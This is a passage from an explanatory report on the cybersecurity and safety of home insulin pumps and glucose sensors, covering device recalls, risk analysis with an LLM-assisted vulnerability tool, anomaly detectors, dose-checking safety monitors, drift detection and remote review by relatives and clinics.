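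Updates often depend on the patient to install them. Some versions of Dario's glucose app could record a reading twice, so the company released a corrected version and asked users to install it through repeated notifications and an email. Mitra and colleagues list 126,271 affected units. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* describes a more serious fault, which could stop insulin delivery in more than 17,700 Tandem Mobi pumps. Patients could get the correction through the phone app. Both faults were accidental, but a security fix delivered this way would also leave some patients unprotected until they installed it.

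Companies can avoid this by updating devices automatically. *The IoT Within Us*, a blog post from the software security company Black Duck, reports that St. Jude Medical did so in January 2017 for Merlin@home, a transmitter that communicates with implanted heart devices. Insulin pumps are harder to update without the user's help, because a pump that restarts at the wrong moment could interrupt treatment.

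The most serious problem may be that possible attacks are not investigated. Unexplained low blood sugar is common in diabetes, and a patient who has it will usually suspect a miscounted meal or extra exercise. Medtronic, which makes MiniMed pumps, told users in its *URGENT FIELD SAFETY NOTIFICATION* what to do if they suspected that their pump's settings or insulin delivery had changed unexpectedly, but this only helps users who already suspect a change. If they do report it, the report goes into a database of mostly ordinary malfunctions. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse event reports for ML-enabled devices from 2015 to 2024, and about 92% of them described malfunctions, which could include unrecognized attacks.

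Hospitals can assign someone to investigate, although they don't always. Black Duck cites a survey from the late 2010s in which only 22% of healthcare organizations had a plan for responding to security incidents involving medical devices.

### Security recalls of home devices

Manufacturers and FDA have issued several security warnings about devices that patients use at home:

| Date | Device | Weakness | Remedy |
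|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Johnson & Johnson insulin pumps | An attacker could cause an overdose | Warning to more than 100,000 patients |
| January 2017 | Merlin@home transmitter | An attacker could tamper with an implanted heart device | Automatic update |
| August 2018, expanded October 2021 | Remote controllers for older Medtronic MiniMed pumps | Someone nearby could trigger an unwanted bolus | Stop using the controller, turn off the remote feature and return the controller |
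| June 2019, repeated January 2023 | Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps | Someone nearby could change settings and control insulin delivery | Replacement pump |

The two Medtronic recalls show how long a weakness can last at home. FDA announced the pump recall in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). Medtronic couldn't update the pumps, so patients had to switch to another model (ACP, *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps*, 2019). Three and a half years later, the company decided to notify users of the affected pumps again (Medtronic, *URGENT*, 2023). FDA still lists the recall of one model as open, which means some pumps remain uncorrected or in use (*Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT522K Insulin Pump*, 2020).

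The number of people at risk is uncertain. ACP reports that the 2019 warning might affect about 4,000 patients in the United States. Mitra and colleagues cite a Class II recall of more than 64,000 pumps for the same kind of weakness. The larger figure may include pumps outside the country or no longer in use.

The remote controllers were simpler to deal with, because patients could stop using them and keep the pump. In October 2021, Medtronic extended that recall to anyone it believed had bought a controller and might still have one of the older pumps, according to FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps*. It was a Class I recall, according to McKeon's *FDA Recalls Medtronic Insulin Pump Controller, Cites Cybersecurity Risks*. Mitra and colleagues put the number of affected users at more than 90,000.

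Niu and Lam describe a 2017 study of the Dexcom G4, a glucose sensor whose wireless signals had no encryption. The researchers could forge its readings, and they proposed a more secure way for it to communicate. Newer products generally encrypt their signals, but Niu and Lam warn that the quality of protection varies.

Some patients get around the limits of their own devices. Niu and Lam describe projects in which people with diabetes extracted data from Dexcom sensors to view on their phones, or automated their own insulin delivery before companies offered it. Security measures that block strangers may also block these patients, who may be reluctant to give up an old pump they can still access.

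None of these products used machine learning to decide doses, but a learned model connected to a poorly secured sensor or pump would be exposed in the same way.

### Whether an attack has harmed anyone at home

None of these records contains a confirmed case of an attack harming a patient at home. FDA knew of no confirmed harm when it issued the 2019 pump warning, according to AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019). An FDA official quoted by 24x7 said the risk would be significant if the weakness remained. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack on a BGMS.

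Niu and Lam searched the research literature up to February 2025 and listed the documented attacks on automated insulin systems. They labeled two entries "real-world", but these are the Medtronic pump recall and the notice about remote controllers, not actual attacks. The other entries come from experiments or theory. Their search is now more than a year and a half old, so an attack may have happened since.

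For an individual patient today, an ordinary fault is a much greater danger than a deliberate attack. Unlike attacks, accidents have caused many known injuries. The Tandem Mobi false-alarm recall alone involved more than 1,200 injuries, and Newsroom America's report on it mentions no attacker.

Comparing known faults with known attacks isn't entirely fair, because faults are easier to find. A defective batch of insulin pumps produces hundreds of similar complaints, while one falsified reading produces a single unexplained episode of low blood sugar. The lack of known attacks on home devices is good evidence against large-scale attacks, which would probably have left a pattern, but weaker evidence against an isolated attack on one person.

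### The comparison with hospitals

Hospitals also have serious security problems. According to an FBI notice cited by Mitra and colleagues, about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. Mitra and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for homes, and not every vulnerability lets an attacker change a patient's treatment. They also cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products, but 741 of the vulnerabilities were in health IT applications, which hospitals are more likely to run than patients are.

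Malware has also infected medical devices in hospitals. According to Black Duck, the US Department of Veterans Affairs found 181 malware infections in its medical devices between 2009 and June 2016. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers around the world and demanded payment, infected a piece of imaging equipment in a US hospital. The Veterans Affairs figure exists partly because the department was looking for infections, and nobody counts device infections in patients' homes this way.

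A successful attack in a hospital can reach more people because many patients share the same scanner or monitor. Elnawawy and colleagues add that some models retrain on recent patient data. An attacker who controlled a shared device for long enough could corrupt that data, and the retrained model might make mistakes with future patients. A personal glucose sensor serves one person, but many home systems send their data to a company's cloud server, and an attack on that server could reach thousands of homes at once. The researchers in the 2024 experiment assumed that the server was secure.

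Physical distance also protects many home patients. Bluetooth has a short range, and both Medtronic warnings involved someone near the pump. Niu and Lam cite early experiments in which researchers controlled a pump from at least 20 meters away, and a 2012 demonstration at 300 feet. An attacker would still have to find a particular patient and get fairly close, for little apparent gain. Hospitals are more attractive to criminals because they have more to lose and more money to pay a ransom. But distance does not protect against someone who lives with the patient, or against weaknesses that an attacker can exploit over the internet.

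These comparisons suggest that home systems are harder to maintain and investigate, but they don't show that homes suffer more attacks than hospitals or that the same device is easier to break into at home. The manufacturer of the app doesn't know which router the patient has, the sensor company can't fix the phone, and the patient may not know that anything is wrong. A hospital may handle maintenance and investigations badly, but it can make someone responsible for them. The manufacturer of a home product has to assume that nobody in the household will do anything about security.

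### Looking for weaknesses before sale

If households can't be expected to find security weaknesses, manufacturers have to find them during design. Public documents suggest that many don't look very hard, though some may do more than they publish. Mitra and colleagues read the summaries that manufacturers submitted to the FDA for ML-enabled devices. For more than 65% of the devices, the summary either gave no information about a security assessment or described an inadequate one. No summary before 2014 mentioned a security assessment, but mentions have become more common since.

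Analysts commonly assess risk with failure mode and effects analysis, which means working out how each component could fail. Elnawawy and colleagues object that this method shows little about how a weakness in one part affects the rest of the system. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) start from the whole system. They model the device as a set of control loops and work out how each loop could become unsafe. In an insulin system, the main loop runs from the sensor to the controller, the pump and the patient's glucose, then back to the sensor.

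Hallajiyan and colleagues list five steps, which might look like this for an insulin system:

1. Identify the losses to prevent, such as the patient's death.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them, such as severe low glucose.
3. List the system's control actions, such as delivering a bolus.
4. Work out when each action would be unsafe. A bolus is unsafe if the patient's glucose is already low, or if the patient has just had another bolus.
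5. Set constraints that prevent those situations. For example, the system must not deliver a correction bolus based on a reading that it can't authenticate.

An analyst then looks for ways an attacker could break the constraint. For example, someone could alter the glucose value in the sensor, on the wireless link, on the phone or on the server. Accidents can break the same constraint, so the analysis helps with safety as well as security.

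Mitra and colleagues applied the approach to d-Nav, with low glucose as the hazard and excess insulin as the unsafe action. Their system map had to cover two versions because the model can run either on the phone or in the cloud. They traced a nine-step path from the unpatched home router to an excessive insulin dose. Testing only the app would have missed the start of that path.

Such an analysis requires knowledge of medicine, machine learning and security, as well as a search through long lists of known vulnerabilities for every part. Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD, a software tool, to automate much of this work. The analyst supplies a map of the system and a description of the device and its model. SAMD finds the names of technologies in the device's documents and looks up each one in a public database of known vulnerabilities, taking up to ten of the most recent entries. A large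 language model selects the entries that could let an attacker put false data into the device, then outlines a possible attack for the manufacturer to guard against.

The researchers tested SAMD on five devices. It found all 30 technologies that the documents named and retrieved 165 vulnerabilities. The language model selected 57 of these as relevant, and the researchers confirmed 36 by hand, a precision of 63.2%:

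| Device | Purpose | Selected by SAMD | Confirmed by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 |
| KIDScore D3 | Helps select embryos | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing by camera | 17 | 8 |

d-Nav, the only one of the five that works without a practitioner's direct involvement, had the lowest precision, at 44%, though with only nine entries this could be chance. A false alarm here costs an analyst a few minutes. A missed vulnerability could be more serious, so the researchers also checked a random 22 of the 108 entries that SAMD had rejected. They found no relevant ones, which is encouraging. But if as many as 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a sample of 22 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing them all.

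Hallajiyan and colleagues report that the attack outlines were 95.3% accurate. That figure is an average across devices, so the single outline for KIDScore counts as much as all 17 for IDx-DR. Of the 36 outlines, 32 (89%) were correct. Two other language models judged the outlines, and nobody tried the attacks on a real device. The researchers recommend that a person review the results.

SAMD's main advantage is speed. The researchers estimate that an analyst would need five and a half hours to do the work that SAMD did for IDx-DR in about three minutes. A manufacturer could therefore repeat the search every week after the device is sold and warn patients about a particular sensor or phone. SAMD used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, so a newer one might select vulnerabilities more accurately.

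Vulnerabilities still need to be fixed after a faster search finds them. When the researchers checked, 14 of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities had no fix, and three of those 14 were rated critical. Even a patient who installed every update would have remained exposed to all 14.

SAMD also depends on what manufacturers disclose. The public documents for d-Nav listed its operating systems and communication methods but not its hardware details, and an analyst can't search for flaws in unknown parts. A manufacturer could supply those details for its own product, but not for the router in a patient's home. The limit of ten recent entries per technology is another weakness for home use, because an old phone or router may still have flaws that its maker fixed years ago in newer versions. Of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities, 35 dated from 2025.

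## Automatic checks and safe limits

Software can check every glucose reading, including those that arrive while the patient is asleep, and it needs no medical training from anyone in the household. That makes it the obvious candidate to replace the missing observer. But a nurse who doubts a sensor can take a drop of blood, while software on a phone or pump usually has only the data from that same sensor. What a check can catch depends on what other information it has:

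| Check | What it compares | Independent information | Errors it must miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rule | Each reading with fixed limits | General facts about the body | Any wrong value inside the limits |
| Anomaly detector | New data with past normal data | Usual patterns among glucose, insulin and meals | Errors that resemble normal variation |
| Safety monitor | A proposed dose with the patient's estimated state | Rules about when a dose is dangerous | False readings that make a dangerous dose look right |
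| Drift detector | Recent weeks with an earlier period | Long-term history | Sudden errors, and faults present from the start |

### Plausibility rules

The simplest check rejects readings that a living person is very unlikely to produce, such as a glucose level of zero or a jump from 110 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes. Stricter rules catch more errors but also flag more correct readings.

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) tested a tight set of rules on simulated patients. Glucose had to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and it could rise by no more than 3 mg/dL or fall by no more than 5 mg/dL between readings. On one simulator, the rules missed 32% of dangerous situations and gave false alarms on 2% of safe readings. On the other, they missed almost no dangerous situations but gave false alarms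 on 99% of safe readings, so the same limits were apparently too loose for the first set of virtual patients and far too tight for the second.

A slow error can pass even these tight rules. Suppose a patient's true glucose stays at 100 mg/dL while a failing sensor drifts upward by 2 mg/dL per reading, which is within the limit of 3. After 40 readings, or 3 hours and 20 minutes, the sensor shows 180, and the calculator in the earlier example recommends 1.4 units of insulin, which would lower the patient's true glucose to 30.

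Accurate readings can also break the rules. When glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, readings taken five minutes apart differ by 10 mg/dL. An alarm is useful then, but the patient can't tell from it whether to distrust the sensor or drink some juice.

### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns its limits from readings taken during normal use and flags new data that differ too much from them. It can consider several signals together, so it may flag a rise in glucose to 180 mg/dL that follows no meal, even though 180 is unremarkable by itself. In *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues placed such a detector on the cloud server of a blood glucose management system, where it inspects each reading before the forecasting model receives it.

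They found that training on everyone's data can make a detector less sensitive. One of the 12 patients in their dataset often had high glucose without any attack, so falsely high readings blended in and the detector missed many of them. The researchers therefore looked for patients whose data would make better training material, using a method they call risk profiling. They simulated the attack from the 2024 experiment on each patient's records and scored its effect at every time step:

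risk = severity weight × (forecast without attack − forecast under attack)²

The weights ran from 2 to 64, and the highest applied to attacks that made low glucose look high. An attack that moved a forecast from 65 to 185 would score 64 × 120² = 921,600, twice as much as one that moved it from 90 to 210. The researchers had no access to specialists, so they chose the weights themselves. They then grouped patients whose scores were similar over time and trained the detectors only on the three patients the attack affected least. Two of these three had the highest proportion of normal glucose readings in the dataset, which gave the detectors a clearer pattern to learn.

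A year later, in *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) extended the method to two hospital datasets, one for predicting death and one for predicting sepsis. They also added some attacked readings to the training data to keep the detectors from becoming so strict that they flagged harmless readings. Compared with training on normal data from all patients, *ROAST* raised the detection rate by an average of 16.2% against attackers without access to the prediction model and 3.93% against attackers with access.

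These are relative gains, so a detection rate of 50% would rise to about 58% in the first case. The average covers nine combinations of detector and dataset. In one of them, on the hospital mortality data, detection improved by 89.8%, while the average gain for the other eight would be about 7%.

On the glucose data, the largest gain from selecting training patients was 27.8%, for a simple detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbors in the training data. MAD-GAN, a more complex detector that learns how several signals change together, could not improve because it had already caught every attack in the 2025 experiment when trained on all 12 patients. A manufacturer might therefore benefit more from choosing a different detector than from selecting which patients to train on.

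Even with ROAST, detectors missed almost three in ten attacks on average across all the datasets, four types of attack and five detectors. ROAST raised the average detection rate from 65% to 71% for the patients most vulnerable to attack. The weakest result was against an attack that adjusts its false readings in several small steps. Detectors trained with ROAST caught 62% of these attacks, compared with 65% for detectors that also trained on attacked readings but used data from all patients.

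ROAST also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could choose false readings that mislead the forecast but look normal, and Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that this could lower the detection rate. They tested only deliberate attacks, so the results don't show how well the detectors would catch a leaking pump or a badly made sensor. The glucose data came from only 12 people, so it is also unclear whether the selection method would work for other patients.

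### How many alarms are real

Catching more errors is useful only if patients can act on the alarms. In ROAST's test against attackers with access to the model, the share of the nearest-neighbor detector's alarms that were real (its precision) fell from 60% to 39%. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data, and both attacks and dangerous sensor errors are rare at home.

A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 8,640 readings in 30 days. Suppose that one of them is dangerously wrong, and that a check flags 90% of such errors and 1% of correct readings:

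- false alarms: 8,639 × 0.01 = about 86
- real alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- share of alarms that are real: 0.9 ÷ 87.3 = about 1%

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, although the check sounds accurate. A patient who ignored every alarm would almost always be right.

Counting 86 separate alarms assumes that the readings are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one reading doesn't make a false alarm on the next more likely. In practice, neighboring readings share their causes. Someone who lies on the sensor for half an hour may produce six suspicious readings in a row, and an app can combine these into one alarm. A real error may also last half an hour. The result then depends on how the false alarms cluster:

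| Assumption | False alarms in 30 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Independent readings, one alarm per flagged reading | 86 | 1 in 97 |
| Independent readings, grouped into half-hour episodes | 84 | 1 in 85 |
| False alarms in runs of six, grouped into half-hour episodes | 14 | 1 in 17 |

The last row assumes the check catches 90% of real episodes. Grouping barely helps if false alarms are scattered at random, because they rarely fall in the same half hour. It helps a lot if they occur close together, though 16 of every 17 alarms would still be false.

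An app could also wait for two flagged readings in a row before sounding an alarm. If readings were independent, that would reduce false alarms from 86 a month to about one. It would prevent few of the false alarms that come in runs, and it would delay each real alarm by five minutes. In that time, a patient whose glucose is falling can go from the first shaking to confusion.

The 86 false alarms a month amount to about three a day, and whether that is tolerable depends on what each one requires. If each requires a fingerstick, that is fewer tests than the hospital guidance recommends on a sensor's first day. But about one of the three would come at night, and many patients already get frequent alarms. In *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, a survey of 838 people with diabetes devices, 43% reported alarms several times a day, so alarm fatigue is a danger.

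Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would be hard to reach with some of the detectors in ROAST. The researchers set most of the detectors to treat half of the training data as abnormal. A detector trained that way on normal readings alone would flag roughly 4,300 of a patient's 8,640 readings each month. The researchers kept these settings fixed to compare training methods fairly. A product would need a stricter threshold for flagging readings, and would then miss more attacks.

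### Monitors that judge the dose

Another approach is to check each action before the system carries it out. A safety monitor between the controller and the pump compares each proposed dose with the patient's estimated state. This check doesn't depend on why a dose is wrong, so it can catch wrong doses caused by a software fault, a corrupted setting or an attack on the controller.

Zhou and colleagues (2021) built a monitor for an artificial pancreas, as researchers usually call an automated insulin delivery system. They derived 12 rules from a hazard analysis like the one described for d-Nav. One rule forbids increasing insulin when glucose is below target and falling and the insulin still active exceeds a certain amount. A dose of 1.4 units might be fine for a patient whose glucose is 180, but this rule would block it for a patient whose glucose is 100 and falling, with 2 units still active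 from lunch.

The safe amount of active insulin differs between patients, so the researchers learned the monitor's thresholds from simulated runs that ended in danger. They simulated 20 patients for about 12 hours each, starting from different glucose levels, and injected faults into the controller. Some faults froze a glucose value or raised it to the maximum, and others changed the insulin dose. They tested 882 faults per patient, for a total of 17,640 runs.

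In three patients for whom the researchers reported both kinds of threshold, those learned from other people missed 21% to 28% of hazards, while those learned from the patient's own data missed at most 2%. For a new user at home, the monitor would therefore need several days of data before it worked at its best.

On average, the monitor warned about two hours before the hazard, because insulin takes hours to act. It then either stopped insulin or gave the maximum dose, depending on the hazard. This prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. A decision tree, a standard machine-learning method, warned earlier but prevented only 40.3% and caused 227 new hazards, because it often intervened when nothing was wrong. The researchers note that a pump can only add insulin. If too much is already in the body, stopping the pump may not be enough.

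### KnowSafe

The same group tried to improve the response as well as the warning. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, combined medical rules with machine learning in a monitor that works in four steps:

1. Two neural networks forecast the patient's glucose, one for the next 30 minutes and one for the next two hours.
2. If either forecast leaves the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, a planning algorithm looks for a path back to the target that doesn't change glucose too abruptly.
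3. Another network works out the insulin doses that should produce this path.
4. The monitor replaces the controller's doses with its own until the patient is back in the target range or the time for a safe correction runs out.

Training penalizes the networks for physiologically impossible forecasts and for doses that break the safety rules. The monitor also alerts the patient, who can make the correction by hand, but the published results assume that the monitor acts automatically.

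The researchers again used 20 simulated patients and 17,640 runs with injected faults. Without a monitor, 6,545 of the runs became hazardous. They repeated those runs with KnowSafe and several alternatives:

| Monitor | Hazards averted | Runs in which glucose fell below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 0 |
| One network that imitates a healthy controller | 85.4% | 39 |
| Same design as KnowSafe, without the rules | 52.7% | 66 |
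| Rules alone | 50.9% | 370 |
| Mathematical model of the patient | 21.1% | 716 |

KnowSafe's remaining failures were also mild. Most were high readings, and glucose never went above about 202 or below about 66.

The number of averted hazards isn't enough to judge a design. The network that imitates a healthy controller intervened in 96.9% of the 11,095 runs that were safe without any help, and made 21.3% of them hazardous. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of the safe runs and caused no new hazards. Each run covered 12.5 hours, so if real patients behaved like the simulated ones, this rate would mean about three unnecessary interventions in 30 days, which is far better than 86 alarms.

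These results probably wouldn't hold for real patients. The simulated patients ate nothing and took no exercise, as if asleep after dinner. Each patient's networks were trained on three-quarters of that patient's runs and tested on the rest, which contained the same kinds of fault. Simulated glucose is also easier to predict. The short-range network's error (RMSE) was 0.38 mg/dL in one simulator and 2.85 in the other, compared with 6.35 and 7.69 in two datasets of recordings from real patients.

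KnowSafe also depends on accurate sensor readings. In the main experiment, the faults corrupted the values inside the controller while the monitor still received the true ones. The monitor would not have this independent information if the sensor itself were wrong. If the sensor showed 180 when the patient's glucose was 100, nothing in the reading would cause the monitor to block the 1.4 units of insulin. Like the controller, it might even add more.

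Zhou and colleagues tested a partial remedy. A separate detector compared each sensor reading with a forecast, added up the differences, and flagged an attack when the total crossed a threshold. KnowSafe then used glucose values that the software had reconstructed from earlier, trusted readings. The share of hazards averted fell only to 88.7%. The detector caught all the obvious attacks, and the more gradual ones it missed were too small to cause harm in the simulation. But this approach needs an initial period of trustworthy data, which is missing if a sensor reads wrong from the day the patient puts it on, as some of the recalled Libre 3 sensors may have done.

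The 2021 monitor is five years old, and KnowSafe dates from 2023, though the researchers revised it in 2025. None of the experiments described here, including ROAST in 2026, tested a monitor on patients wearing it. The KnowSafe researchers considered a live test too dangerous, and they note that recordings from real patients contain too few hazards to substitute for a live test. A trial could begin more safely by running the monitor silently beside an ordinary pump and recording when it would have intervened. That would measure false alarms during real meals, exercise and illness, but showing how often the monitor caught a rare fault would require many patients.

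### Detecting slow changes

The checks described so far test a single reading or dose. Drift detectors look for gradual changes in the data or in a model's performance over days or weeks. They may show that a model no longer suits the patient or that a new sensor behaves differently from the old one, but they can't prevent an immediate overdose.

A common method compares the distribution of recent data with the distribution in the training data. Leung and colleagues, whose model warns of low glucose an hour ahead, used a score that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. They calculated it for each of the model's 29 inputs and took the average. They then checked whether high scores meant worse warnings:

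| Change | Drift score | Effect on the model's warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose runs high for three days | 0.009 | Misses more lows |
| Every reading is 20 mg/dL too high | 0.020 | Misses more lows |
| Patient wears the sensor only 20–30% of the week | 0.024 | Little change |
| Glucose swings widely for three days | 0.042 | Catches more lows |
| Random noise of 5% in the readings | 0.144 | More false warnings |

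The two changes that made the model miss low glucose had the lowest scores. An alarm set to catch a sensor that reads 20 mg/dL too high would also go off for patients who wore their sensor less often or whose glucose swung widely, even though the model still worked well for them. The researchers warn about such false alarms, which could lead a manufacturer to retrain or withdraw a good model.

Leung and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of evidence: changes in the inputs, several measures of performance, and changes in which inputs influence the model most. When they added noise, for example, the model began to rely more on how erratically glucose was changing. That shift, together with the rise in false warnings, suggests a sensor problem rather than a change in the patient's habits.

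However, measuring performance requires knowing the true glucose levels. The researchers altered the sensor readings themselves, so they could compare the warnings with the original data. At home, the software usually checks a forecast against readings from the same sensor an hour later. If that sensor always reads 20 mg/dL too high, a true low of 60 appears as 80. The model gives no warning, the later readings show no low, and the software counts the result as correct. Only fingersticks, symptoms or a different sensor would reveal the error.

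Retraining could make matters worse in that case, because the model would learn from the faulty readings. A manufacturer should therefore find out whether the patient or the sensor has changed before it updates the model. A few fingerstick tests over several days could help show which one has changed.

### Limits that work without detection

Every check misses some errors, so designers also limit the damage an undetected error can do. The simplest limit is a maximum dose, which holds even if the sensor, the forecast and the patient are all wrong, as long as the part of the pump that enforces it still works.

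But a cap has to allow the largest dose the patient may need. The earlier example of a 60-gram meal eaten at a glucose level of 200 required 8 units, so the cap must be at least 8 units. An 8-unit cap would stop a dose of 30 units but allow the 1.4 units that could take a patient from 100 to 30. A separate limit on doses that the pump gives without the patient's approval can be much tighter. If the pump could add no more than 0.5 units an hour as a correction, the same error would lower glucose by about 25 mg/dL for each hour it lasted. The tighter limit would also slow treatment when glucose really is high.

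In the 2021 experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested ten of their simulated patients with OpenAPS, an open-source controller that already had a maximum dose and could adjust itself to the patient. Despite these safeguards, 33.9% of the runs with injected faults became hazardous. The share ranged from 6.7% for one patient to 92.4% for another, so a limit that protects one person may do little for the next. In about 7% of the hazardous runs, the danger began before the fault did, so the controller itself had caused it.

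Many insulin pumps also suspend delivery when glucose falls below a set level or when they forecast that it soon will. This protects a sleeping patient if the sensor is accurate, but a sensor that reads too high delays or prevents both the suspension and the low-glucose alarm.

A falsely low reading causes the opposite problem, because the pump withholds insulin the patient needs. At a background rate of 0.8 units an hour, eight hours of suspension would withhold 6.4 units. Stopping insulin is therefore not always safe. For example, false blockage alarms on Tandem Mobi pumps cut off their users' insulin. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of alarms in children's diabetes care, lists a "maximum suspension" alarm among those of automated systems, so some designs warn about long interruptions.

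When the sensor signal disappears or the software flags it as unreliable, an insulin pump can stop adjusting the dose and return to preset delivery, the background rate that the patient and clinician programmed in advance. This is usually safer than stopping insulin or continuing to act on bad data, since the rate suits the patient on an ordinary day. However, that rate may be too high after a long run and too low during an infection. It also doesn't correct for a large dose that the pump gave just before the switch. In that case, a short suspension followed by preset delivery might be safer, provided that the pump has accurately recorded the insulin it gave.

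The review also lists alarms for leaving automatic mode and for "blood glucose required," which prompts the patient for a fingerstick. A fingerstick provides a measurement that doesn't depend on the sensor, which most software lacks. The app can request one before a large correction dose, for example, when a false reading would do the most harm. If the fingerstick shows 100 and the sensor shows 180, the app can withhold the dose and advise the patient to replace the sensor. This check works only if the patient is awake and willing to test.

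A model can also withhold a forecast that is too uncertain, for example when glucose in an hour could be either low or normal. The app could then prompt the patient to test again in 20 minutes.

Withholding uncertain forecasts works only if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. A sensor with a steady error produces smooth, ordinary-looking data, and the model may assign high confidence to a wrong forecast. Patients could also misinterpret a missing forecast. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who saw that the model was deferring to them withheld needed treatments more often than those who worked without the model. An app that withholds a forecast should therefore tell the patient that it can't predict whether glucose will be low and explain what to do next. For a pump that runs overnight, the designers have to choose that next step in advance, because the patient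 may not see the message until morning.

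## Supervision from a distance

A message on a phone does nothing for a patient who is asleep, but the app can send the same message to someone who is awake. A relative can follow the readings on their own phone, a clinic can review uploaded data, and a manufacturer can compare data from all its customers. None of them has to enter the home, but they differ in what they see and how soon:

| Observer | What they usually see | Typical delay | What they can do |
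|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | One person's current glucose and alarms | Minutes | Call or wake the patient; if nearby, give sugar or do a fingerstick |
| Clinic | Weeks of glucose readings, often with insulin doses | Days to months | Change doses or settings, contact the patient |
| Manufacturer | Complaints, returned devices and sometimes readings from many users | Weeks to months | Warn users, correct the software, recall the product |

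The delay matters more when an error does harm quickly. Glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute drops from 100 to 50 mg/dL in 25 minutes, so only the relative has a realistic chance of stopping the effects of a single wrong dose. If the app's settings make every dose slightly too large, a clinic that notices a week later can still prevent most of the harm. Undetected atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke over months or years, so a review within days is usually soon enough, but some other heart-rhythm disorders can kill within minutes.

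### Relatives who follow the readings

Research on relatives has mostly looked at sleep and worry. In several studies covered by *Experiences of Young People and Their Caregivers of Using Technology*, parents said a glucose sensor had saved their child's life at night. Other parents lost sleep because of false alarms or fear of low blood sugar. Another review, *Intermittently Scanned and Continuous Glucose Monitor Systems*, describes a study of 46 children in which those with sensors slept better than those without, but their parents slept worse because they checked glucose more often.

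These studies concern sensors in general, not remote following. A parent's belief that an alarm saved a life isn't a measured reduction in severe lows, though it may well be correct.

A relative in the same house can check a doubtful glucose reading with a fingerstick. *Examining the Relationship between Nighttime Glucose Values in Youth* reports this as one of the ways parents check on a child at night. A relative in another city can call the patient and, if nobody answers, call a neighbor or an ambulance. That relative may also have to decide whether a gap in the readings means a dead battery or an emergency.

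### How often clinics look

Readings can reach a clinic within minutes but go unreviewed for weeks. *Parents' views about healthcare professionals having real‐time remote access* describes a trial of automated insulin delivery in children aged one to seven. The app sent glucose and insulin data to the cloud every five to ten minutes, and staff could use the data to advise parents during scheduled and unscheduled contacts. This access doesn't mean that staff see each reading as it arrives.

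In ordinary diabetes care, patients visit the clinic about every three months. In *A conversation with David Maahs, MD, PhD*, the Stanford pediatrician describes the older approach as "call us if you have a problem and we'll see you in three months." In an Indian survey, *Knowledge, attitude and practice on continuous glucose monitoring and self-monitoring*, 104 of 126 professionals said they reviewed sensor reports at follow-up visits. This figure is self-reported and doesn't cover the time between visits.

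Some data never reach the clinic. At a children's hospital in Dallas, only 60% of patients with Dexcom sensors were sharing their readings in early 2024, according to *November 11, 2024, T1DX‐QI Learning Session, Journal of Diabetes Abstracts*. The barriers included having no phone or an incompatible one.

Stanford's 4T program for young people with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes looks much more often. Kurtzig, Addala and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantitative Framework for Evaluating the Performance of Algorithm-Directed Whole-Population Remote Patient*, describe weekly reviews in the first year after diagnosis and monthly reviews after that. Software ranks the patients by urgency, and diabetes educators decide what to do. The software flags a patient for review if, during the week:

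- less than 65% of readings were between 70 and 180 mg/dL
- more than 4% were below 70, or more than 1% were below 55
- time in range fell by more than 15 percentage points from the week before
- more than half of the data were missing

These thresholds are better at finding trends than single events. A sensor takes 2,016 readings a week, and 1% of that is about 20 readings, or 100 minutes. A patient could spend a dangerous hour at 45 mg/dL one night without triggering either low-glucose flag. A pump failure that kept glucose high for a full day would reduce that week's time in range by at most 14 percentage points, just under the limit.

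Kurtzig and colleagues reviewed their records and found that, even in this program, a quarter of the intervals between a patient's appearances on the dashboard were longer than 20 days. They now track the patients who have waited longest.

### What remote review achieves

The trials measure whether remote review improves diabetes control, not whether it catches device errors. Their main outcome is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months.

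*A randomized trial comparing supplemental video care and asynchronous remote monitoring* (Crossen, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 65 young people with high HbA1c to one of three groups for six months. One group had usual care. Another also had a monthly video visit with a physician. For the third, the same physician reviewed each patient's data monthly and gave advice by text or phone. Nearly all the participants wore a sensor.

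With data review, final HbA1c was 0.1 points lower than with usual care (95% confidence interval 1.2 points lower to 1.0 higher), so the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. With video visits, it was 1.0 point lower, just short of statistical significance. A remote reviewer who correctly spots a problem still has to persuade someone at home to act on it, and the physician judged that families had followed none of the advice after 45% of the data reviews, compared with 22% of the video visits.

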